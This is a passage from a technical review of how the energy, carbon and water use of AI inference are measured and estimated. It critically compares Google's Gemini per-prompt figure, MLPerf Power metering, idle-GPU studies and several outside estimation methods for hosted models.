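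PUE applies to the energy of the servers, so multiplying a GPU reading by PUE alone still leaves out the CPU, memory and fans. A fuller conversion is

E_facility = (E_GPU ÷ g) × PUE ÷ (1 − i)

where g is the GPU's share of the server's energy while it works, and i is the share of the servers' total energy that they use while idle. Storage and network equipment need a further allowance unless g already covers them.

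### Metering at the wall

An external meter can measure the whole server and remove the need to guess g. *MLPerf Power* (Tschand, Rajan and colleagues, 2024) describes an optional energy measurement of this kind in MLPerf, an industry benchmark for the speed of machine-learning systems.

For data-centre inference, a power analyser approved by the benchmarking organisation SPEC measures the electricity the server draws. A second computer, called the Director, synchronises its clock with the server's, starts the test and logs the analyser's readings. An initial run finds the highest current and voltage so that later runs can use a fixed measuring range, which is more accurate. Tests shorter than 60 seconds repeat until they reach that length. Dividing the samples processed per second by the average power in watts gives samples per joule.

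The measurement boundary includes the computing machines' processors, memory, drives and fans, and the network connecting the machines. It excludes separate storage machines and the building's cooling. This favours liquid-cooled systems, because the measurement includes an air-cooled server's fans but not a building's liquid cooling. Tschand and colleagues leave the fair measurement of liquid cooling to future work.

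The organisers also reject rated power and PUE as shortcuts. Rated power often greatly overstates the real draw. PUE describes the building, so a building with a good PUE could still contain an inefficient server, and the organisers could not verify every company's claimed PUE.

MLPerf Power counts only the active part of a test. That suits comparisons between machines, but a commercial service also has quiet hours.

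### Google's measurement of Gemini

In August 2025 Google published a figure that includes those hours. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) metered the machines that run Gemini, the company's AI assistant, while they served real users. The chips are TPUs, accelerators that Google designs, so this is not a GPU measurement.

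Each machine has a host tray, with CPUs and memory, and one or more trays of accelerators. The team recorded the power of the trays at their power supplies and matched the machines to the models they were running, including supporting models that classify, rank and route prompts. The team added up the energy over a day or longer, multiplied it by the site's PUE, and divided by the number of prompts.

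The result for the median text prompt in May 2025 was 0.24 Wh, or 864 J:

| Part | Energy per prompt | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators while active | 0.14 Wh | 58% |
| CPU and memory while active | 0.06 Wh | 25% |
| Idle machines | 0.02 Wh | 10% |
| Data-centre overhead | 0.02 Wh | 8% |

The idle machines are either spare capacity for traffic peaks and failures or between jobs. The overhead corresponds to a PUE of 1.09, the average that *How much energy does Google's AI use?* (Vahdat and Dean, 2025) gives for Google's data centres.

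The boundary excludes users' devices, the internet outside Google's network, data storage and model training. It also excludes the network inside the data centre, which the team estimated to be negligible for a text prompt but did not meter for this figure.

Elsworth and colleagues also calculated a narrower figure of 0.10 Wh, meant to resemble an outside benchmark. It counts only active accelerators, and only in the tenth of data centres with the lowest energy per prompt. They stress the 2.4-fold gap between this and their wider figure as a reason to agree on boundaries, but part of the gap comes from the choice of data centres. In the most efficient tenth, all four parts together come to about 0.17 Wh, so the wider boundary raises the figure by a factor of about 1.7. Including the less efficient data centres raises it by another factor of 1.4.

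Google's ratio of 1.72 between total energy and the energy of the active accelerators is probably too low for scaling up a reading from NVIDIA's sensor. Google's 0.14 Wh for the active accelerators is a power-supply measurement of whole accelerator trays, which covers more than the chips. Google's hosts and cooling may also be more efficient than those of a typical GPU server.

### What the median hides

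Google's published "median" is one model's average energy per prompt, not the middle value from measurements of individual prompts. Elsworth and colleagues calculated the average for each model, ranked the models by it, and used the average of the model that served the prompt at the halfway point.

An invented service with three models shows how this can behave:

| Model | Energy per prompt | Share of prompts, first month | Share of prompts, second month |
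|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.10 Wh | 40% | 55% |
| Medium | 0.24 Wh | 50% | 35% |
| Large | 3.00 Wh | 10% | 10% |
| Google-style median | | 0.24 Wh | 0.10 Wh |
| Average of all prompts | | 0.46 Wh | 0.44 Wh |

The median falls by more than half because some users move to the small model, while the average barely changes. The large model uses most of the energy but does not affect the median.

Elsworth and colleagues prefer the median because a few prompts, with very long texts or on underused machines, use so much energy that they would distort an average. The median is suitable for describing a typical request, but estimating the service's total electricity requires the average and the number of prompts, and Google published neither. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, gives summarising dozens of books as an example of a prompt that would probably use more energy than the median (quoted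 in Crownhart, 2025, *In a first, Google has released data on how much energy*). The figure also excludes image and video generation.

Google withheld the lengths of prompts and answers, and the share of prompts that each model served. The Decoder criticised the missing prompt lengths, and so did Shaolei Ren, a researcher at the University of California, Riverside, who is quoted in Calma's *Google says a typical AI text prompt only uses 5 drops*. Without the lengths and the model shares, nobody outside Google can convert its 0.24 Wh figure into energy per token or compare it fairly with a benchmark. A short answer from a large model and a long answer from a small one could both use 0.24 Wh.

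Because the paper doesn't report the mix of models, it is also hard to interpret Google's claim that energy per median prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025. The paper attributes a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to better use of machines. The claim implies a median of about 8 Wh in May 2024, higher than any energy estimate in the paper's review of earlier work. Some of the fall may have occurred because the median prompt moved to a smaller model, as in the invented example. Vahdat and Dean state that no independent party had verified the data.

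Even so, Jae-Won Chung, who leads the benchmark work at the University of Michigan, told Crownhart that the study was the most comprehensive analysis so far.

The highlights of Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) contain no new figure for energy per prompt. According to The Heart of Tech's *Google’s Environmental Report Splits the AI Story in Two*, the report repeats the 33-fold reduction. In *Google’s exponential path to climate-wrecking digital bloat*, Joshi (2026) notes that Google's total electricity use rose from 31 TWh in 2024 to 43 TWh in 2025, and he blames generative AI. Ordinary text prompts can explain little of the increase, since the extra 12 TWh would cover about 137 billion median prompts a day, or 17 for every person on Earth. Training, heavier AI requests and Google's other services must account for most of it.

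### Loaded but idle

The 10 percent idle share is for Google, a very large operator. Other operators can have far higher shares, because a GPU with a model in its memory draws a lot of power even when it has no requests to process.

Lei and colleagues recorded the power and activity of 756 GPUs in a university cluster once a second for 31 days in early 2026. They called a GPU "execution-idle" when, for at least five seconds, it had a program loaded but its computing and memory activity stayed below 5 percent and little data moved in or out.

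In one job, an L40S, a data-centre GPU, drew about 110 W while its program was running but had no work to do, and about 35 W once the program had ended. The GPU keeps its clock speed high while it waits, probably so it can respond quickly when work resumes. In a controlled test, the power was still high after 2,048 seconds, or about 34 minutes.

Across jobs of at least two hours, execution-idle used 10.7 percent of the GPU energy during which a program was loaded. For jobs that served models to users, it used 48 percent. To see whether this was peculiar to a university, the team replayed public records of request times and lengths from commercial services, using a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on L40S GPUs:

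| Record | Share of time idle | Share of GPU energy idle |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen chat | 14% | 7% |
| Qwen reasoning | 18% | 8% |
| Azure chat | 29% | 17% |
| BurstGPT chat | 72% | 52% |
| Azure code | 76% | 65% |

Reasoning requests keep a GPU busy for longer, which leaves fewer idle periods. Code requests have short outputs, so the GPU soon finishes and is idle again.

These shares don't describe the original services, because the team scaled the traffic down to a smaller, fixed number of GPUs and ran one model on one type of GPU for 30 minutes. A faster GPU would finish the same requests sooner and be idle for longer. The replay figures also include gaps of any length, unlike the cluster figures. Google moves models between machines as demand changes, which should reduce idle time.

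Operators can also send requests to fewer GPUs and leave the rest unused. In a test with eight GPUs and the Azure code record, this cut total GPU energy by 44 percent. But the 95th-percentile response time, which only the slowest 5 percent of requests exceed, rose by at least 80 percent. Fast replies therefore depend partly on spare capacity, so the electricity it uses is part of the service's energy use.

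### One answer carried to the whole facility

Qwen 3 32B used 95 J of GPU energy for an average conversational answer in the tests by Chung and colleagues, on one B200 with a batch of 512. Suppose that the GPU accounts for 60 percent of the server's energy and that the building has a PUE of 1.2:

- The server uses 95 ÷ 0.6, or about 158 J, including the GPU.
- The building's overhead raises this to 158 × 1.2, or 190 J.
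- If idle machines use 10 percent of all server energy, the total is 190 ÷ 0.9, or 211 J (0.059 Wh).

The first two steps happen to double the GPU figure. According to Elsworth and colleagues, MIT Technology Review also doubled the GPU figure in its 2025 estimates to cover everything outside the GPU.

The third step is the least certain. This table changes only the idle share, using values from Google and the replayed records:

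| Idle share of server energy | Energy per answer | Multiple of the GPU figure |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 190 J (0.053 Wh) | 2.0 |
| 10% (close to Google's) | 211 J (0.059 Wh) | 2.2 |
| 17% (Azure chat) | 229 J (0.064 Wh) | 2.4 |
| 52% (BurstGPT chat) | 396 J (0.11 Wh) | 4.2 |
| 65% (Azure code) | 543 J (0.15 Wh) | 5.7 |

By comparison, lowering the PUE from 1.2 to Google's 1.09 would reduce each total by only 9 percent. Raising the GPU's share of server energy from 60 to 70 percent would reduce it by 14 percent.

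The replayed shares apply to GPU energy alone, so using them for the whole server assumes that the host has the same idle share. A more serious problem is that the last two rows combine heavy idling with a batch of 512, which could describe a server that is full by day and empty at night. If requests arrive slowly all day, the batches are small and the 95 J no longer holds. At the 12.85 J per token that Verma measured for single requests on an H100, a 627-token answer would take about 8,000 J of GPU energy before any allowance for idle time, the host or the building.

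An operator can avoid most of these assumptions by metering all the machines assigned to a service for at least a day and dividing the energy they used by the number of answers, as Google did. That total includes small batches and idle hours in their actual proportions.

### Carbon and water

Emissions and water use depend on where the electricity comes from and how the data centre is cooled. A study that reports only energy has a narrower scope, but its energy figures are not less accurate as a result. Anyone who knows the local emissions and water use per unit of electricity can calculate both from those figures.

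Mytton points out in *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts* that Google metered the energy but calculated the emissions and water. It used company-wide averages for the calculation. For carbon, Elsworth and colleagues multiplied 0.24 Wh by 94 g of CO₂ equivalent per kWh, which gives 0.023 g. They added 0.010 g, mainly for manufacturing the hardware, and reported a total of 0.03 g.

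The 94 g factor is market-based, which means it credits Google for the clean energy it buys. A location-based factor uses the emissions of the grids that supply the data centres. Ren and Alex de Vries-Gao, who studies data centres' energy use, told Calma that Google should have reported both. The paper does give the location-based factor for 2024, 345 g per kWh. With that factor, the prompt's emissions come to about 0.09 g, three times the published figure.

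To estimate water use, the team multiplied the energy of the computing equipment by 1.15 litres per kWh, the average for cooling Google's data centres, and reported 0.26 mL, or about five drops. Ren and de Vries-Gao objected that this leaves out the water that power plants use to generate the electricity. Mukherjee (November 2026) repeated the objection in *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops*.

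In *An example of what I consider a misleading article about AI*, Masley replied that Google had clearly stated what its figure covered and that critics should give the missing number. He used a US average of 4.52 litres of water per kWh for power plants and got a total of 1.62 mL per prompt. He had rounded the energy up from 0.24 Wh to 0.3 Wh. Without the rounding, the total is about 1.3 mL, which is five times Google's figure but still small. He agreed with Ren that Google was wrong to compare its on-site water use with Ren's earlier estimates of up to 50 mL, which included power plants.

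The choice of carbon factor also affects Google's yearly totals. Brandt (2026) reports in *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* that the company's electricity use rose by 39 percent in 2025 while its operational emissions fell by 2 percent. This is possible if the emissions figure is market-based, because Google also bought more clean energy.

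## Estimating energy for hosted models that outsiders cannot meter

Customers of a hosted model see its answers, token counts, speed and price, but not its size, the hardware it runs on or the batch size. They may not know which model answered. For example, OpenAI introduced a router with GPT-5 that sends each request to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model.

People disagree about how much this leaves to guesswork. Boris Gamazaychikov, head of AI sustainability at Salesforce, told MIT Technology Review in 2025 that closed providers were serving up "a total black box". Masley, in *Reactions to MIT Technology Review's report on AI and the environment*, replied that AI is complicated but not a complete mystery, because we know a lot about the machines OpenAI uses. Both are partly right. Outsiders can guess the type of server fairly well, and the type limits how much power the server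 can draw, but they can't see the batch size, which changed the energy per token by a factor of up to 74 in the decode measurements of Qwen2.5 7B.

### Open models as stand-ins

Outsiders can meter an open-weight model and assume that the hosted one is similar. According to Willison, MIT Technology Review's reporters did this with Llama models after OpenAI, Anthropic and Google refused to share useful figures.

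Using an open model to estimate a hosted model's energy can mislead even when both come from the same company. When OpenAI released the weights of GPT-OSS 20B and 120B in 2025, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, ran both on a server with eight A100s and measured the energy with CodeCarbon. For answers of 25 tokens, or about 19 words, the 20B model used 0.49 Wh per prompt and the 120B model used 1.84 Wh. The larger model's figure is about five times the 0.34 Wh that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently given for the average ChatGPT query.

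The energy measured for GPT-OSS 120B was probably high because the eight GPUs were nearly idle and their power was divided among few prompts, not because the model needs more energy per token than the models behind ChatGPT. The test is still useful for comparing the seven models that Hugging Face ran on that server, but it can't show how much energy a ChatGPT answer uses.

### Counting operations

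For two years, the usual figure for a ChatGPT query was 3 Wh, which Alex de Vries published in 2023. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (2025) traces it to an estimate for GPT-3.5 on A100 servers running at full power. That estimate assumed 4,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens per query, far more than most chats involve.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, made a new estimate for GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main general-purpose model:

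- GPT-4o uses 100 billion active parameters. At two operations per parameter, each token takes 200 billion operations.
- An answer of 500 tokens takes 100 trillion operations.
- An H100 can do 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so at full speed it would need 0.1 seconds. At 10 percent of full speed it needs one second.
- Each H100 accounts for up to 1,500 W, including its share of the server and building, and draws 70 percent of that on average.

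One second at 1,050 W is 1,050 J, or about 0.3 Wh.

OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's size. Epoch AI's best guess was 200 billion parameters in total, but it assumed 400 billion, with a quarter of them active, to avoid underestimating the energy. The 500-token answer is also longer than the average of about 260 tokens in a large dataset of chats.

The 10 percent is harder to check. Epoch AI based it partly on what companies charge to run Llama 3.1 405B. If an H100 rented for $2 an hour and ran at its full 8-bit speed, a million output tokens would cost about 22 cents. The average price was $3.50, about 16 times as much. If the hosts made no profit, their GPUs ran at about 6 percent of their full 8-bit speed. Epoch AI rounded this up to 10 percent but applied it to the 16-bit speed, which is half as high. These two changes nearly cancel, since 6 percent of the 8-bit speed is about 12 percent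 of the 16-bit speed.

The 10 percent figure also implies a batch size. During decode, a dense model with 16-bit weights needs very roughly 20 to 30 requests per batch to reach 10 percent of an H100's arithmetic speed. A mixture-of-experts model that activates a quarter of its weights needs about four times as many, because the GPU still reads nearly all the weights. Epoch AI's assumptions therefore correspond to a batch of about 100 requests. If OpenAI ran much smaller batches, the estimate would be too low.

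Epoch AI reports that other reasonable assumptions give estimates from 0.1 to 4 Wh. Long prompts raise the estimate to about 2.5 Wh with 10,000 input tokens and almost 40 Wh with 100,000. For these figures, Epoch AI assumes that the computation needed to relate tokens to each other grows with the square of the prompt length. It notes that Google must have found a more efficient method for its million-token prompts, and that OpenAI may have one too.

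GPT-4o is also small by current standards. msandbu points out in *How big is a fish* that newer models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus plausibly use several times more energy per token. Boettiger assumes 300 billion active parameters for a commercial frontier model and calls this an informed estimate. Using that number in Epoch AI's calculation would triple the result to 0.9 Wh.

Epoch AI's newer estimate is 0.6 Wh for a free chatbot's reply to a 100-word message (Ostrovsky 2026, *What you need to know about AI energy use*). Unlike the earlier 0.3 Wh estimate, it includes a share of the energy used to develop the model. Ostrovsky still estimates that one response takes about 100 trillion operations, so including development energy may account for most of the increase.

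### Response time multiplied by server power

In *How Hungry is AI?*, Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues (2025) estimated the energy use of 30 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek. They started from response times and speeds published by Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks hosted models.

They present the method as a way to fill gaps in the metering studies. They point out that Husom and colleagues tested only small open models and left out data-centre overhead, that Samsi and colleagues excluded proprietary systems, and that Yang and colleagues measured vision models but no language models. They fault Luccioni and colleagues for ignoring proprietary models, water and carbon emissions.

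Jegham and colleagues describe the scope of earlier studies mostly accurately, but the ten-task study by Luccioni and colleagues does report carbon emissions. Jegham and colleagues also say that Samsi and colleagues measured power across prompt lengths, but that study did not vary prompt length. The study by Jegham and colleagues covers far more of the models people use, but they metered none of them.

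Their formula is

E = (L + n ÷ R) × (P_GPU × U_GPU + P_other × U_other) × PUE

- L is the wait for the first token, n the number of output tokens, and R the speed in tokens per second.
- P_GPU and P_other are the maximum power of the server's GPUs and of its other parts.
- U_GPU and U_other are the fractions of those maximums that the team assigns to one request.

The estimate for a large model is based on an assumed server with eight H100s or H200s and a maximum draw of 10.2 kW, including 5.6 kW for the GPUs. The GPUs are assumed to draw 45 to 60 percent of their maximum and the other parts half of theirs, with eight requests sharing the server. One request's share is then about 6.5 percent of the GPUs' 5.6 kW plus 6.25 percent of the other parts' 4.6 kW, or 0.65 kW. Multiplying by a PUE of 1.12 for Microsoft's data centres gives about 0.73 kW.

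If an answer takes 2.5 seconds, the estimate is 2.5 s × 0.73 kW, or about 1.8 kJ (0.51 Wh). Doubling the assumed batch size from 8 to 16 halves the estimate to about 0.25 Wh, because the observed response time stays the same. In the team's own test for GPT-4o, the estimate fell by 43 percent, because they also assumed GPUs draw more power with a larger batch.

They justify the batch of 8 by noting that the first token usually arrives in less than a second, as earlier studies had found with batches of 4 to 16. However, a server with continuous batching can admit a new request while it is still working on hundreds of others, so a short wait does not rule out a large batch. Chung and colleagues metered batches of hundreds of requests on a single B200.

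Response time is useful for these estimates because it can include work the customer doesn't see. For GPT-5 with a prompt and answer of 1,000 tokens each, the estimates rise from 2.3 Wh with minimal reasoning to 17 Wh with high reasoning. The direction of this change is plausible because a model that reasons for longer also takes longer to reply.

### When a slow service looks wasteful

Several of the published estimates are hard to believe when set side by side. These are for a short exchange, with 100 input and 300 output tokens:

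| Model | Host | Estimated energy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Amazon | 1.27 Wh |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Amazon | 0.24 Wh |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Amazon | 0.11 Wh |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Amazon | 0.05 Wh |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 19.3 Wh |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Microsoft | 2.4 Wh |
| GPT-4o | Microsoft | 0.42 Wh |
| GPT-4o mini | OpenAI | 0.58 Wh |

The two 70B Llama models have the same design, and Jegham and colleagues assume the same servers and PUE for both. The fivefold difference therefore comes entirely from the speed of the services that Artificial Analysis tested. The table also lists a 1-billion-parameter model as using twice the energy of an 8-billion-parameter model.

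For DeepSeek-R1, the team attributes the gap between the two hosts to DeepSeek's less efficient hardware and data centres. The PUE values they use, 1.27 for DeepSeek and 1.12 for Microsoft, explain a difference of only 13 percent. They assume the same maximum power for both types of server, so the remaining factor of about seven comes from a difference in response time.

A slow response may mean that the server is inefficient, but it may also mean that many requests are sharing it. Take two invented services that run the same model on identical servers. Each server accounts for 5.84 kW, including the building's overhead:

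| | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sharing the server | 8 | 64 |
| Time per answer | 2.5 s | 5 s |
| Actual energy per answer | 0.51 Wh | 0.13 Wh |
| Estimate with an assumed batch of 8 | 0.51 Wh | 1.01 Wh |

Service B takes twice as long as Service A and uses a quarter of the energy, but its energy estimate is twice as high. Time spent in a queue causes a similar error, because the formula assigns it the same energy per second as time spent generating text.

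This could explain the result for GPT-4o mini. Jegham and colleagues found that the model was slower on OpenAI's service than on Microsoft's, and concluded that OpenAI runs it on older A100s. They supported this with a statistical test of energy values calculated from those speeds. For longer answers, the two services' values differed significantly whether they assumed OpenAI used A100s or H100s, so the test shows that the speeds differ but can't identify the GPU. Epoch AI also notes that GPT-4o mini is slow for a small model, and that a provider can serve a model more cheaply by generating tokens more slowly. OpenAI charged less than a tenth as much for GPT-4o mini as for GPT-4o. If the low price reflects large batches, GPT-4o mini uses less energy than GPT-4o.

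Other tools now present these estimates as measurements, although only the response times behind them were measured. In its calculator, Prismatic Labs labels the estimates "Empirical (Tier 1)", gives them an uncertainty of 50 percent, and describes them as energy that Jegham and colleagues measured.

### Starting from the whole server's output

The batch size no longer matters if the calculation uses the whole server's output in tokens per second. A server that draws 7 kW and produces 2,000 tokens per second uses 3.5 J per token, however many users share it.

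This is the approach of Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, a Microsoft study that later appeared in the energy journal *Joule*. Leaving out a factor for future efficiency gains, their formula is

E = PUE × P × n ÷ (3.6 × S)

where P is the server's power in kW, n the number of output tokens and S the server's total speed in tokens per second. Dividing by 3.6 converts kilojoules to watt-hours.

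The study drew 10,000 random combinations of inputs from plausible ranges instead of choosing a single value for each input. The ranges were centred on 70 percent of the server's maximum power and a median answer of 300 tokens, with PUE mostly between 1.05 and 1.40. For three open models with more than 200 billion parameters, the median was 0.31 Wh per query, and half of the results fell between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. With a median answer of 5,000 tokens, typical of reasoning models, the median rose to 3.91 Wh.

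A server at 7.14 kW (70 percent of 10.2 kW) and a PUE of 1.2 would have to produce about 2,300 tokens per second to use 0.31 Wh for 300 tokens. Outsiders can't observe this speed for a hosted model. The team took its speeds from NVIDIA's published benchmarks of open models on fully loaded servers. All eight members work at Microsoft, which runs OpenAI's models in its data centres, but they didn't use readings from those machines. The only link to hosted models is the assumption that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are of similar size.

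For open models, it is possible to compare the estimates with measurements. The metered figures here are from the ML.ENERGY benchmark by Chung and colleagues, as Oviedo and colleagues list them. They cover only the GPUs, with average answers of about 365 tokens. Both sets of estimates cover the whole facility, with 300-token answers:

| Model | Metered, GPUs only | Oviedo and colleagues | Jegham and colleagues |
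|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.04 Wh | 0.09 Wh | 1.27 Wh |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.21 Wh | 0.39 Wh | 2.23 Wh |

Converting a GPU reading to a figure for the whole facility means multiplying it by about 1.4 to 2.4, which would raise the metered figures to at most 0.10 and 0.50 Wh. The Microsoft estimates agree with these figures. The estimates based on response time are 13 and 4 times higher. Some hosts may run much smaller batches than the benchmark did, but response times alone can't identify them.

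The close agreement is partly because both the benchmark and NVIDIA's tests used busy servers. The test used by Oviedo and colleagues is also easy to pass, because a published figure counts as consistent if it falls within the middle half of their simulated results. That range is wide mainly because the simulated answers vary in length, with the middle half running from 129 to 618 tokens. A stricter test would compare estimates and measurements for answers of the same length.

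They also convert some measurements from newer B200 GPUs to H100s by multiplying the energy by 2.8, the ratio of the two GPUs' speeds. But a B200 also draws more power, and Chung and colleagues found a median energy saving of only 35 percent, or a factor of about 1.5. With that factor, the metered DeepSeek-R1 figure would be about 11 Wh instead of 20.9 Wh, which is closer to the estimate of 10.6 Wh and so strengthens their case.

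A more important problem is that the study compares its median, 0.31 Wh, with Altman's average. It estimates that a billion ordinary queries use 0.7 GWh, or 0.7 Wh each, which is more than twice the median. Long answers raise the average to about 0.5 Wh, and a 31 percent allowance for uneven demand, spare servers and networking accounts for the rest. The median leaves out that allowance, so it describes a typical query on a busy server.

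If a tenth of the queries had long outputs, the total would rise from 0.7 to 1.7 GWh. Those queries would use over 60 percent of the energy, while the median energy per query would hardly change.

In its June 2026 account of the study, Microsoft gives 0.16 to 0.60 Wh as the energy of a typical query, without explaining that a quarter of the simulated queries used more. It also describes the result as 4 to 20 times lower than "previous measurements", but most of the higher figures that the study lists are estimates. The measured one, about 1 Wh for Llama 3.1 70B, comes from an AI Energy Score test without batching. That figure is valid for the test but doesn't describe a busy commercial service.

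### Matching closed models to metered ones

In September 2026, Sustainable AI Group released CLEER (Closed-model Latent Energy Estimation Range). Sasha Luccioni, who led the ten-task comparison of image and text models, launched the company, according to TheRouter's *AI Sustainability Research Pushes for Transparency on Model Energy Use*.

The group first metered more than 20 open models, with 20 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, in over 2,400 test runs that varied the hardware, the batch size and how each model was spread across GPUs. It then matched each closed model to the open models with the most similar observed performance, and used those models' measured power curves to estimate the closed model's energy per token.

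Matching a service to measurements by its speed has an advantage over assuming one batch size for every service. The measurements include large batches, in which each user's answer arrives slowly but takes little energy, so a slow service doesn't necessarily get a high estimate. But the match can be ambiguous, because a given speed could come from a large model in a small batch or a smaller model in a large one, and those could differ greatly in energy per token.

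Google's Gemini models run on TPUs, whose energy outsiders have no tool to measure, so the group estimates these models separately. It starts from the accelerator energy that Google published for Gemini and adjusts it using each model's observed performance and assumptions about the hardware.

CLEER's main results are comparisons between estimates:

- For the same task, the choice of model changed the energy by a factor of more than 30.
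- In about one in five comparisons, the cheaper model had the higher estimated energy.
- The most capable tier of models used nearly four times as much energy as the lightweight tier.
- A typical agent session used 27 times as much energy as a typical chat session with the same model, and a heavy one over 100 times as much.
- Newer models were no more efficient than older ones.

The dashboard uses the same number of tokens for every model, which isolates the energy per token. But some models write many times more tokens than others to complete the same task, so the comparison leaves out a large part of the difference in their energy use in practice.

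The factor of 27 for agents also depends on what counts as one use. *the real energy use of agentic ai* cites a 2026 study by Bai and others in which coding agents consumed roughly 1,000 times as many tokens as an ordinary chatbot interaction. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because the factor of 27 compares whole sessions, while the factor of 1,000 compares a task with a single interaction. Many of an agent's tokens are also repeated input that the server has already cached.

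The default settings of Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* lead to fairly high totals. It assumes a PUE of 1.45, the US average, which raises the energy estimate by 29 percent compared with the 1.12 that Jegham and colleagues use for Microsoft. For carbon, it assumes electricity from on-site gas generators at 640 g of CO₂ equivalent per kWh. Users can change both values.

The group calibrates its estimates against the few figures that providers have disclosed. This is sensible, but agreement with those figures isn't an independent test of the method. The group also has a commercial interest in the method. It invites companies to contact it for the emission factors of individual models, and it allows only non-commercial use of its public data. Its published code makes the calculations easier to check, but outsiders still need figures from the provider to check how well the stand-ins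 match a closed model.

### Formulas based on token counts

The quickest estimates need only the number of tokens and a guess at the model's size. Johnson (2026), in *The Compression Paradox in LLM Inference*, uses

E = 0.15 J × (input tokens + 4 × output tokens) × √N × PUE

where N is the number of parameters in billions. For an 8-billion-parameter model with 200 input tokens, 20 output tokens and a PUE of 1.2, this gives about 143 J.

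Johnson checked the formula on a local GPU with Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The average error was about 35 percent, mostly because the formula does not account for how busy the GPU is. He did not check it on any of the hosted models in his study.

The paper's energy figures also don't match the formula. Johnson reports 0.0066 J per request for GPT-4o mini, with answers of about 20 tokens. Even for a model with only one billion parameters, the formula gives 12 J for 20 output tokens before any overhead, over 1,800 times as much. The reported figure works out to about 0.0003 J per token, about a hundredth of the 0.036 J measured for Qwen2.5 7B in a batch of 256.

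Johnson concludes that DeepSeek's chat model used 17 times as much energy per request as GPT-4o mini. Both models received the same prompts and wrote answers of about the same length, so the difference must come from his assumptions about the size of the models and their providers. The token counts are more informative. When he shortened the prompts by 70 percent, DeepSeek's average answer grew from 21 to 798 tokens, which almost certainly raised its energy use, whatever the energy per token.

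Vartziotis and colleagues offer a more detailed formula for H100s and a simpler one for models whose design is unknown. The simpler one multiplies the number of parameters by a fixed energy per operation. For a 70-billion-parameter model, it gives 0.22 J per output token and 0.26 J per input token. In measurements, the order is reversed, and output tokens use at least several times as much energy as input tokens.

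Vartziotis and colleagues report errors of 5 to 27 percent for the detailed formula, based on four models that Caravaca and colleagues had measured. But they had used measurements from the same study to set the formula's six adjustable constants. The comparison therefore shows that the formula can fit those data, but it is little evidence of how well the formula would predict the energy of another model or server. Vartziotis and colleagues advise recalibrating it for other GPUs, software and batching conditions, which an outsider can't do for a hosted model.

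MIT has described a tool that produces power estimates in seconds and works for many hardware configurations. It is meant for data-centre operators and model developers, who know which hardware they are using.

### What agreement with Altman's figure can show

In a June 2025 blog post, Altman wrote that an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 Wh. He didn't specify the length of the query, the hardware, the mix of models or which equipment the figure covers. Oviedo and colleagues note that it is unclear whether OpenAI measured or estimated the figure.

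Jegham and colleagues cite Altman's figure as support for their method because their 0.42 Wh for a short GPT-4o exchange is "within 19%" of it. The difference is 19 percent of their own figure but 24 percent of Altman's.

The two figures also differ in scope, since Altman's is an average over all ChatGPT queries and the estimate is for a short exchange with one model. In estimating GPT-4o's total energy use for 2025, Jegham and colleagues assume that a fifth of the queries are longer. Their total of 392 to 463 GWh for 772 billion queries works out to 0.51 to 0.60 Wh per query, 50 to 76 percent above Altman's figure.

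Even an exact match with a single average would be weak evidence, because the estimate depends heavily on batch size. Within the range the team considers realistic, the GPT-4o estimate falls from about 0.77 Wh at a batch size of 4 to 0.24 Wh at 16. The match could mean that the team chose the right batch size, or that a wrong batch size and another error happened to cancel.

Three of the estimates come close to 0.34 Wh with quite different assumptions:

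| Estimate | Assumed answer | Energy per answer | Energy per output token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, GPT-4o | 500 tokens | 0.3 Wh | 2.1 J |
| Oviedo and colleagues, large open models | 300 tokens | 0.31 Wh | 3.7 J |
| Jegham and colleagues, GPT-4o | 300 tokens | 0.42 Wh | 5.1 J |

The totals look similar partly because Epoch AI assumed a longer answer. For answers of the same length, the highest estimate would be 2.4 times the lowest. Jegham and Oviedo assumed equally long answers for the two Llama models, but their estimates differ by factors of 6 and 14.

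An average of 3 Wh for an ordinary GPT-4o chat would be far above all three central estimates but still within Epoch AI's range, which extends to 4 Wh. The estimates also cannot be used to determine whether a particular answer used 0.1 or 0.5 Wh.

### Mistral's life-cycle figure

Jegham and colleagues make a second comparison, with a life-cycle assessment by the French company Mistral. For a 400-token response from its assistant, Le Chat, Mistral reported 1.14 g of CO₂ equivalent, 45 mL of water and raw-material depletion equivalent to 0.16 mg of antimony. The figures exclude the user's device.

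Jegham and colleagues' carbon estimate for Mistral Large 2 is 0.82 g for 300 tokens, or about 1.09 g when scaled to 400. The estimate is difficult to check because none of the 30 models in their tables is from Mistral. It also excludes hardware manufacturing, which Mistral's own carbon figure presumably includes, since Mistral's assessment covers the depletion of raw materials, and that comes largely from making hardware. If so, the two figures should not be almost equal.

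Even a match in carbon would not confirm the energy. The 1.14 g corresponds to 3.3 Wh at the 350 g per kWh that Jegham and colleagues use for Microsoft's data centres, and to 20 Wh at 57 g per kWh, a figure for French electricity that Epoch AI cites. Both energy figures are upper limits if part of the 1.14 g comes from manufacturing. Outsiders can't tell how much electricity a Le Chat response uses without the energy figure or the carbon factor.

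### Disclosure by providers

Google's 0.24 Wh for Gemini is the only one of these company figures that comes with a detailed account of how it was metered. Hugging Face's *What kind of environmental impacts are AI companies disclosing?* (2025) warns against comparing it with the figures from OpenAI and Mistral, because the three companies used different and often unclear methods. People still combine the figures. For example, msandbu says the median Gemini prompt produces 500 output tokens, but Google has not published the length, and the number may come from Epoch AI's assumption for GPT-4o.

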